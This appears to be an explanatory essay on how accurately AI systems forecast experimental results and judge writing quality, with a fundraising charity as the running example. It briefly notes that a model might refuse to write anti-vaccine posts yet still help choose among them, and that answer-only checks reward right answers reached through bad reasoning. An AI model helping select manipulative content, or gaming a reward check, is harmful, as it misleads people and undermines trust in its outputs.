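Whether to keep the disagreement or settle it by vote therefore depends on why the labellers disagree. Developers could ask each labeller to repeat a small part of the work a few weeks later, which would be a cheaper way to find out than recruiting hundreds of people. If labellers contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, the disagreement is mostly error and little of it is worth keeping. If they give the same answers again, the developers should check the instructions next, because two people who agree about every comment can still consistently apply a vague definition of "offensive" in different ways.

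## How well AI systems predict whether an output will succeed

Charities, companies and researchers now ask AI systems, as well as people, whether an output is good. If the output has a stated goal, they can compare the system's verdict with what happens instead of with other judges' verdicts.

### Checks and forecasts

Suppose the charity gives an AI system letter A and asks whether the letter has under 300 words, whether its bank details match those on the charity's website, and whether it will bring in more gifts than letter B within 30 days. The system can answer the first two questions by counting the words and comparing the bank details. These are *checks*, because everything that determines the answer is already available. The third question calls for a *forecast*, because the donors haven't responded yet. Similarly, a programmer can check whether a program passes its tests, but can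 only forecast whether customers will still be using it in a year.

If an AI system gets a check wrong, for example by miscounting the words in a letter, anyone can catch the mistake by repeating the check. But rereading the letter won't show that the system wrongly predicted whether it would succeed. A letter can also pass every check and still fail.

A forecast can be about the past. If the charity tested its letters last year and hides the result from the system, the system still has to forecast it. Researchers can therefore test a system on hundreds of old experiments in an afternoon, provided the system hasn't already seen the results.

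### How to score a forecast

We can score an assessor who can't see the answer by writing down the forecast, waiting for the result and measuring how far off it was. The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For the event that A beats B, the scores are:

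| Forecast | Score if A wins | Score if A loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster who always says 0.5 earns 0.25 every time, so she needs an average below 0.25 to show that she knows more than that. She can't improve her average by exaggerating. If A really has a 70 percent chance of winning, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. A forecast of 0.9 earns 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 0.5. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

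(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't remove. Suppose the charity sends letter A, with a true response rate of 2.3 percent, and letter B, with a rate of 2.0 percent, to 1,000 people each. A brings in more gifts about 66 percent of the time, so someone who knew both rates exactly would still have an average score of 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. If each letter went to 10,000 people, her average score would be about 0.07. Her score changes even though her knowledge of the letters doesn't, so we should compare forecasters only on the same questions.

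We also need to compare AI systems' forecasts with simple rules. If new versions of web pages beat the old ones in 76 percent of tests, always forecasting a 0.76 chance of success gives an average Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better. A system that averages 0.20 on those tests does better than a coin toss but worse than that rule. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) made a comparison of this kind for trials of neuroscience drugs. Its language model's average Brier score was 39.9 percent lower than that of forecasts using the drug industry's standard success rates, and the model gave the better forecast for 70 percent of the trials.

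### Simulating 70 survey experiments

In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a large test in *Nature* of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict the effects found in experiments. The test covered 469 experimental effects from 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total.

According to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz, the researchers gave GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants that specified age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. They had GPT-4 answer as each of these people might, rather than predict the effects directly. They then averaged the simulated answers in each condition and calculated the difference between conditions, as they would have done with real participants.

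The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Katharine Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025) gives a correlation of .85 for an earlier version of the work.

The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that GPT-4 did not do well only because it had read the results. The correlations were also high for forecasts from leading open-weight models, which anyone can download.

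The model was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that its estimates were around twice the real effects. A high correlation is compatible with this. If three messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. (People's forecasts were too large as well, according to taz.)

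If the charity plans an experiment using a forecast that is twice the true difference, it will post about a quarter of the letters it needs, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it hopes to detect. It could halve the forecasts first, but the right correction for American surveys may be wrong for fundraising letters.

Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the model and people made partly different mistakes. The forecasts are equally useful for good and bad goals. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose among existing ones.

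The researchers also tried 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower, though still comparable with those of pooled experts.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and several generations of more capable systems have followed. They may well forecast better, but we can't tell how much better from the *Nature* study's main results. Hewitt told Miller that newer models are also harder to test, because they have trained on more of the published studies and some can search the web. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never been online.

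### Why the consultants did so much worse

GPT-4 matched human forecasts that correlated strongly with real effects, although political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade. This difference may arise because the human forecasts in the *Nature* study were pooled, while the practitioners were judged on their individual guesses.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) shows how much averaging forecasts can matter. The forecasters predicted 24 effects from an unpublished experiment on how people see colleagues who express anger at work. The table gives the average correlation between a single set of forecasts and the real effects, and the correlation for the average of all the forecasts.

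| Forecasters | One set of forecasts | Pooled forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | .61 | .87 |
| 107 people from a university's pool of volunteers | .43 | .92 |
| GPT-4, asked 50 times | .75 | .89 |
| GPT-3.5, with 43 usable answers | .03 | .07 |

Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between forecasters and keeps what their forecasts have in common. It did little for GPT-3.5, whose forecasts had almost nothing in common. It also doesn't correct shared mistakes about size. The volunteers' pooled forecasts had a higher correlation than the researchers', but their average squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the researchers'.

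The effects in this experiment were also unusually easy to tell apart. Participants rated the angry colleague on six characteristics, including warmth, competence and being out of control, and Lippert and colleagues say that the high correlations came largely from differences between these characteristics. It's easy to guess, for example, that anger makes someone seem more out of control. The researchers' pooled forecasts could therefore have a correlation of .87 with the results even though they were wrong about a central question of the study. The researchers expected people to judge angry women more harshly than angry men, which didn't reliably happen.

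In a hypothetical example, three messages about a smoking ban move people by 9, 10 and 11 points, and three about gun control move them by 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster who knows only that people are easier to persuade about smoking predicts 10 for each smoking message and 2 for each gun control message. Her forecasts correlate at .98 with the results, but she can't tell which message is best on either subject.

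The 70 experiments in the *Nature* study covered many subjects and kinds of treatment, so some of GPT-4's success may have come from easy distinctions. The model did worse on megastudies, where many treatments aim at the same outcome and there are fewer easy distinctions to make. Campaign consultants usually choose between similar messages on one issue, as the charity does with A and B. People showed the same pattern in the mask-wearing study. They predicted attitudes well but could not predict the effects of messages.

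The charity may also want to know whether A works better for past donors and B for people who haven't given before. A difference in effect between groups is called an *interaction*. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

### Newer models and tests of web pages

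Companies that sell things online constantly run experiments like the charity's. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and counts how many buyers each version gets. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, could pick the winners of 330 such tests from screenshots. The results were mostly disappointing, which is notable because Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such forecasts.

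New versions had won 76 percent of the tests in the collection, so anyone could be right that often by always choosing the new version. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The kappa between the model's predictions and the real winners was 0.14, barely above the zero expected by chance. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

Nearly half of the declared winners had won by margins that could easily be due to chance. If the model were forecasting what shoppers do, it should have done better on the tests with clear results, but it did slightly worse (kappa 0.11, with an interval that included zero). Dooskin suggests that the model's predictions reflected the same conventional ideas about good web design that influenced the collection's compilers when they declared the winners of close tests. Similarly, fifteen human experts agreed with one another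 fairly well (kappa 0.53), but their agreement with the real results was about what chance would produce (kappa about 0).

Dooskin also had the model vote on each test many times and counted only the tests where one version won clearly. Half of the tests qualified, and among those with statistically significant results, kappa rose to 0.31. But he had tried several cut-offs, and a stricter one failed on new tests. When the votes were unanimous, the model was right 76 percent of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 94 percent of the time. There were only 33 unanimous tests, too few to be conclusive. They do show that the model can be consistent without being accurate, since an earlier run had chosen the same version in all 31 tests where both runs made a choice.

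In November 2026 the same company reported much better results. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called UX-1, which Squoosh had trained on records of people browsing websites. For each test, UX-1 simulated 1,000 shoppers on each page and predicted a win for the old page, a win for the new page, or an inconclusive result.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 318 tests |
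|---|---|
| UX-1 | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% |
| Always choosing the new page | 43.1% |

UX-1's kappa, calculated from its published hits and misses, is about 0.75. If this result holds up, a specialised system can forecast close contests far better than the experts. The general-purpose models also clearly beat the simple rule.

There are reasons to wait for an independent test, though. Squoosh built the model, chose the tests and scored the answers, and its agreements with partners keep the data private. Pasula and colleagues also don't know how many of the websites were in UX-1's training data. Any overlap could matter because companies usually keep the page that wins, so browsing records from after a test could reveal the winner.

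The score of 84 percent is also surprisingly high. Companies often plan a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference they expect. Such a test would miss that difference one time in five, so even a forecaster who knew the true difference would wrongly predict a winner that often. UX-1 could legitimately reach 84 percent if most of the differences were large or the tests were bigger than necessary, but Pasula and colleagues don't show that either was the case.

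### Field experiments and individual reactions

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics. For each, the model chose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a claim that there was no relationship. It was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

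The model answered each question repeatedly. It was right nearly every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 percent, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. It had the most trouble with subjects like ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The test covered only the direction of effects, so a charity that already expects two letters to differ slightly would not learn whether the difference is worth paying for.

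Forecasts about particular people are weaker. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, a magazine article in Portuguese, describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7 percent of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reaction would have scored 79.3 percent. In a second test, on likes and dislikes alone, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed some skill, with forecasts that had a correlation of up to .29 with people's choices. Giving the models more information about each person barely helped.

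### Writing persuasively and knowing what persuades

AI systems persuade people much better than this record of forecasting might suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

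AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than members of the public did. It beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win £1,000. In a second experiment, the debaters practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

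In the experiment most like the charity's problem, 18 professional fundraisers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

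These experiments measured how well AI systems produce persuasive text, but didn't test whether the systems could predict which of two texts would persuade more people. The researchers also told the systems to use strategies from earlier experiments, which had already shown that facts about what a donation achieves tend to work.

In the experiments on opinions, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each extra claim persuades people a little more, or whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader. If the second explanation is right, a system can persuade people by making many claims without being able to predict which one will work.

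In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 persuaded people on a range of subjects. But when language models played the person being persuaded, their beliefs didn't change the way real people's did. About half of the real participants barely changed their beliefs, while most of the others changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted. Which AI persuader did best also depended on which simulated audience the researchers used. So a charity that tests its letters on simulated donors might not choose the letter that would best persuade real ones.

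The two abilities can still support each other. In Hackenburg's earlier experiments, AI systems became more persuasive when a model trained to predict persuasion chose among their replies. The model must therefore have had some ability to predict which replies would persuade people. Like UX-1, it had learned from data on how people responded.

### When a forecast deserves trust

Before relying on an AI system's forecast, the charity should ask for the system's scored record on similar cases, evidence that it hadn't seen the answers beforehand, and a statement of how uncertain the forecast is. The charity should also check that its audience is similar to the ones in the record.

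The record of a system's predictions should be long, and it should include the wrong predictions and the score of a simple rule on the same cases. If a system picks the better of two letters 60 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 200 past tests to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. Few charities have run that many, so most would have to rely on other organisations' results and judge whether those cases are similar enough to their own. Hewitt told Miller that in most instances he didn't yet have that level of confidence.

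Training a model on past experiments can help it predict the results of new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for completely new studies were 36 percent closer to the actual distribution of people's answers.

It is hard to rule out leaks, where a system has already seen the answers in training, but researchers can look for signs of them. A system that is remembering answers should do worse on results that appeared after its training ended. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) compared performance before and after the training cut-off for models predicting which biological targets new drugs would aim at, and found almost no drop. This test can miss a leak if companies announced a trial before the cut-off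 and started it afterwards.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used 39 papers released after the models' cut-off dates. Its researchers also searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, CVs and news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models recalled none from the 39 papers, but recalled some from papers the researchers had excluded because their results were already public. A charity can make sure a model isn't recalling results by asking for forecasts of its next mailing before it posts the letters.

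A good record with one audience may not carry over to another. All 70 experiments in the *Nature* study were American, and Bickley notes that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. A charity whose donors are mostly retired farmers in Wales should want to see how well a model has predicted the responses of similar people. Accuracy also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) compares a real survey of American adults with versions simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the questions on which each model came close to the real answers only partly overlapped.

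A system's stated uncertainty is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten results fall inside its 90 percent ranges. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested models on 7,207 registered medical trials and found that language models' 90 percent ranges contained only 58 to 70 percent of the results. It recommends comparing any such model with a forecast made without information about the treatment. A model can predict how patients will fare from information about the disease, even if it has no information about the drug.

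If a system can't meet these conditions, the charity can combine its forecasts with a small experiment. Suppose a model predicts that 4.0 percent of the charity's list would give after receiving letter A and 3.0 percent after receiving letter B. The charity posts each letter to 2,000 randomly chosen people. The model had predicted that 4.1 percent of those sent A would give, but only 2.4 percent do, so its forecasts were 1.7 points too high. It had predicted 2.9 percent for those sent B, but 2.0 percent give, so those forecasts were 0.9 points too high. Subtracting these errors from the forecasts for the whole list gives 2.3 percent for A and 2.1 percent for B, a difference of 0.2 points instead of the 1 point predicted by the model alone.

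van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, show that methods of this kind give the right answer on average even when the model is badly wrong, because the real responses correct it. How much the charity gains depends on how well the model predicts which people will give. If its predictions are unrelated to that, the charity will learn no more than it would have from its 4,000 letters alone.

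## How AI systems judge quality when no outcome settles it

However many letters the charity posts, the results won't show whether Nora is right that letter B is more beautifully written than letter A. The charity can still ask an AI system, which will choose one within seconds. Developers rely on such judgments on a large scale because much of what language models produce (summaries, advice, research reports, stories) has no later result to score it against.

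A language model used in this way is an *LLM judge*. The user gives it a prompt with the task, one or more outputs and instructions about the verdict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three formats, in which the judge scores a single output, chooses between two, or ranks several. The prompt may include a *rubric* (a written list of criteria) or a reference, such as the correct answer to a question. The model replies with text, often reasons followed by a number or a choice, which a program records as the verdict.

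### What a verdict can mean

Suppose the model's reply is "B is better written". The charity can read this in three ways, and each needs a different test:

| Reading | Test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of these editors would choose B | Ask the editors | They choose A |
| B does better on these written criteria | Apply the criteria again with care | A does better |
| Training has left the model with a tendency to choose B | Swap the letters and reword the prompt | The choice changes |

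A prediction about editors is objective in the same way as a survey of the charity's volunteers. A verdict based on written criteria is objective to the extent that the criteria are definite, and people who dislike the criteria can still accept the verdict. If the prompt names neither a group nor any criteria, the model will still choose, because training made some choices more likely than others. This stable tendency to choose can be called a preference, though the word doesn't imply that the model enjoys anything. No outside standard exists by which such a preference could be wrong, and Nora has no obvious reason to defer to it.

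Swapping the order of two texts is an easy way to test whether an AI judge's preference between them is stable. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of creative texts. GPT-4o-mini chose the text in the same position both times in 79 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62 percent, and Kimi-K2.6 in 11 percent.

A judge that chooses the same text in both orders can still be poor at predicting human preferences. On pairs where a judge chooses by position, it matches the human preference in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4 percent overall, which implies, ignoring ties, about 72 percent on the pairs where it chose the same text both times. Kimi-K2.6 chose the same text both times much more often, but those choices matched people's only about 57 percent of the time.

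Testing a judge's predictions requires human verdicts, which the charity may have hoped to avoid paying for. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, reduce the number needed by choosing which outputs people rate. They draw 20 random subsets of the outputs and keep the one where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then rate only that subset. This gave equally good estimates of the judge's reliability with about a third fewer human ratings, though the method still requires some.

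### Comparing texts without mistakes

Many tests of LLM judges include pairs in which one output is wrong, so a judge can do well by spotting mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. They had 20 language models respond to writing tasks in English and Chinese, from poems to product reviews. They discarded about 15 percent of the responses for factual errors, bad grammar or ignoring the instructions, and trained annotators scored others from 0 to 3. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs. Each pair was included only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least a point.

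A score on this benchmark measures how well a judge predicts the annotators' preferences. Fourteen general-purpose models, told to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best reached 68.7 percent on the English pairs. Models designed to reason at length had no consistent advantage, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 percent in English.

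A much smaller model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. It is a *reward model*, a model trained specifically to score or compare outputs. Ying and colleagues attribute its success to writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But two other reward models that also reason first scored only 56.8 and 62.5 percent in English, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Still, RM-R1's result shows that the annotators' preferences had a pattern that a model could learn, and that the other judges mostly missed it.

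Style may not fully explain the pattern. Ying and colleagues say they matched the responses for length, but the preferred English responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues tested more recent judges on a sample of these pairs, though not the strongest models of autumn 2026. The judges averaged 57.7 percent without a rubric and 57.8 percent with one. With the rubric, one of the eight judges did better, one did the same and six did slightly worse.

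These scores don't show that the models have bad taste, because the annotators' scale gave its top mark to originality and stylistic flair. Someone who prefers plain prose could reject many of the annotators' choices without being wrong. But a company that uses one of these judges to find out what readers with the annotators' tastes would like will get poor predictions.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

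Developers who can't afford many human ratings often ask several models instead and check whether they agree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed on 78 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.39, and cites this as support for using them on subjective questions. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as the fundraising managers were. Language models have often learned from overlapping text, so they may share mistakes.

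Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this inference. They used 1,182 AI answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges rated the answers on the same three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between two raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
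|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | .53 | .47 | .42 |
| Hallucinations | .35 | .36 | .24 |
| Linguistic acceptability | .36 | .36 | .21 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, an AI judge agreed with a person 88 percent as closely as two people agreed with each other. The figure fell to 66 percent for hallucinations (made-up claims) and 58 percent for linguistic acceptability. On those two criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as closely as people did. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores reflect something that people weigh differently.

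They compared individuals with individuals because an average of three people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. If they had compared each judge with the average, the correlation for task quality would have been .52, and the judges would have seemed to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe hallucinations as a subjective criterion, but whether an answer contains a made-up claim is a matter of fact, even if raters disagree about it. They also classify accuracy as subjective in another part of the study, on medical advice. Their results therefore seem to separate criteria that are easy to verify from harder ones, some of which are objective.

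Huang, Liu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026). Drawing on earlier studies, they hold that well-prompted judges reach the level of human agreement. In their own study, five judges from different model families rated conversations in which AI systems offered emotional support. Individual judges' results correlated at .47 to .63, and the figure for all five together was about .84. Huang and colleagues put the ceiling for human raters at about .45.

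The figure of .84 overstates how good the judges are. Under the formula illustrated by Hönekopp's study of faces, the average of five raters whose scores correlate with one another at .52 has a reliability of .84. If individual people agree at .45, the average of five people would have a reliability of about .80.

These figures also measure only agreement among judges. When Huang and colleagues compared the judges' scores with people's own ratings of real support conversations, the correlation was about .40, and a measure that handles ties better gave .15. They attribute the lower figure to the human ratings bunching near the top of the scale.

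In both papers, LLM judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and at least roughly as much as people agree with one another. The two teams draw different conclusions from this. Huang and colleagues think that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, and that agreement between separately developed judges is a reason to trust them. Mukherjee and colleagues think that agreement between judges is no evidence that they agree with people until someone has checked.

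Mukherjee and colleagues are right about any verdict that claims to predict what people would say, because the only way to test that claim is to ask people. If a verdict applies written criteria, Huang and colleagues have a better case for not using people's judgments as the standard, since people may apply the criteria carelessly. But then there must be another way to check whether the judges applied the criteria correctly. Huang and colleagues made a start by creating artificial test models for which theory predicted how the scores should differ, and 13 of the 16 predictions were right.

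### Judges that weigh the same things differently

Judges may disagree because they assess the outputs' attributes differently or because they give the same attributes different weights. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall. In separate prompts, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

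Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better. Yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. (These figures leave out two judges that went mainly by position.)

The judges seem to have had different priorities, like conference reviewers who agree about a paper's originality and rigour but weigh them differently. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from its choices. A given judge's weights were nearly the same whichever half of the data they used, but different judges' weights had an average correlation of only .61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. In practice, a preference fixed by training amounts to a stable set of weights like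 these.

Average agreement was high, but when judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66 percent of the time about which response had the more correct final answer, and 64 percent of the time about which was more factually accurate. Chance would give about 50 percent. Cao and colleagues discuss this as evidence that judgements about attributes can be subjective too. But if two judges disagree about which final answer is right, at least one has probably made a mistake, so some apparent differences in priorities may be factual errors.

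A user can adapt an AI judge to predict a particular set of verdicts by replacing the fixed weights it gives to different attributes. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the verdicts in part of each dataset. On the rest of the data, average agreement with the verdicts rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset in which style revealed the answers, the average gain was 4 points. The right weights depend on whose verdicts the user wants to predict, since longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

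### Whether to trust a single verdict

A charity comparing two letters needs to know whether the verdict on them is right, and an average over thousands of comparisons is only a rough guide to that. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) examined individual verdicts by panels of 5 to 17 judges. The majority was wrong on 34 percent of items from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two AI answers, and on 23 percent of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

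They then estimated which verdicts were risky without using the right answers. An item gets a high risk score if the panel doesn't clearly favour either answer, or if individual judges' confidence doesn't match what the rest of the panel would suggest. Where the data allow this test, the score also rises if swapping the answers or altering the rubric changes the verdict. When they kept only the lowest-risk half of the items, the error rate fell to 6 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on Chatbot Arena.

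The method cut the error rate by about three quarters on exam questions, but by less than half on preferences. The difference isn't surprising, because a Chatbot Arena label records one visitor's preference, and another visitor might have chosen the other answer. Some of the "errors" on preferences may be correct predictions of what most visitors would say.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues found little sign that AI judges have trouble with the same cases as people. If they did, the charity could use the judges to find letters that need a closer look. Seventeen fairly small open models and eight people rated 1,600 summaries of news articles. Estimates of the summaries' quality from the two groups had a correlation of .37. The correlation was only .15 for difficulty, which the researchers measured by how far the ratings of each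 summary strayed from what its quality and the raters' strictness would predict.

When only the larger models and the three expert raters were included, the rank correlation rose to .69 for quality but was .09 for difficulty. The models had particular trouble with consistency (whether a summary matches the facts in the article), while people had more trouble with coherence. A charity that asks its editors to look only at letters on which small models disagree may therefore miss letters that people would find hard to judge.

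### One number for a contested word

Suppose a funder asks a model to rate how novel a research plan is. "Novel" could mean that nobody has published the idea, that it combines known methods in a new way, or that it would surprise an expert. A plan to run a standard test on a language that nobody has tested is novel in the first sense but would hardly surprise an expert. If the model outputs 7 out of 10, the funder can't tell which sense the score reflects.

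In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what they mean. They distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where a word such as "tall" may have only one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. A funder can deal with ambiguity by choosing a meaning and with vagueness by setting a threshold, but a criterion such as "novel" probably needs both.

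To comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Librarians would also have had to decide what counts as a depiction, but they might have noticed that they were making that judgment.

A human reviewer who writes "novelty: 7" has also chosen one meaning of the word without stating it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models are cheap enough to apply one reading on a huge scale, that people tend to treat a model's fluent answer as final, and that institutions usually have procedures for challenging an interpretation. The last point may not hold for peer review, but when two reviewers use different meanings, they often give different scores, which may prompt an editor to ask why. If a model applies the same meaning every time, its scores will look reliable and give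 the editor no such reason to ask.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. The funder can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning it has in mind or by asking for a separate score for each.

Separate scores can also reveal changes that an average hides. Huang and colleagues had judges score AI systems from 1 to 10 on nine qualities of emotional support. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for restraint, or knowing when not to give advice, fell by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its restraint score by 3.46 points.

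### A rubric for "well written"

"Well written" is at least as ambiguous as "novel". The charity might try to pin it down with a rubric that awards one point for each criterion:

| Criterion | How to check it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in spelling or grammar | Proofread | 1 | 1 |
| Makes its request in the first three sentences | Look | 1 | 0 |
| Uses nothing from a list of clichés | Search | 1 | 0 |
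| Readers can say afterwards what the money is for | Ask ten readers | 1 | 1 |
| Has a voice of its own | Judge | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 |

The first four criteria are checkable, and an LLM judge could apply three of them without asking readers. Nora can accept that A scores 4 and B scores 3 and still say that B is better written.

She could also point out what the rubric misses. B opens with a story, which delays the request, and the rubric can't distinguish a slow opening that readers enjoy from one that wanders. B uses "every little helps" as a joke, but a search for clichés will count it as a fault. The rubric also doesn't cover the way B's last line echoes its first. The charity could add a criterion for that, but a dull letter could meet it too.

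The fifth criterion allows for taste, but the others can outweigh it. If "has a voice of its own" is worth three points instead of one, B wins by 5 to 4. Somebody has to choose the number of points, as with the price of a subscriber, and that choice largely decides the result. Without the fifth criterion, every point would be checkable, and A would win by 4 to 2. The rubric would then be more objective but further from what Nora meant.

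Rubrics and references seem to help AI judges most when the verdict depends on things that someone can write down. Chen and colleagues found that rubrics raised judges' average accuracy from 55 to 71 percent on one set of research reports with fairly explicit criteria, but made almost no difference on creative writing. The largest improvement, from 55 to 82 percent, came from giving judges a reference when they had to decide whether a final answer was correct.

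### What developers can reward

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, a program or person scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from automatic checks, rubrics or human approval.

Automatic checks are most useful where there is a known answer, as in much of mathematics. Even then, comparing an answer with the solution takes some care. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to make this comparison in *CompassVerifier*, give the example of a task to simplify an expression, where an unsimplified answer can be mathematically equal to the solution and still be wrong. They left proofs and open-ended problems out of their benchmark because these have no simple right or wrong answer to match.

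Rubrics extend this kind of training to tasks like giving medical advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each question and rewarded the model for meeting the criteria. Compared with training on a single overall rating from an LLM judge, their best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. These gains are relative, so a 31 percent gain would raise a score of 40 to about 52. HealthBench also uses rubrics to score answers, which may partly explain the larger gain there.

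Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. A check of the final answer rewards a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics. It also describes a study in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

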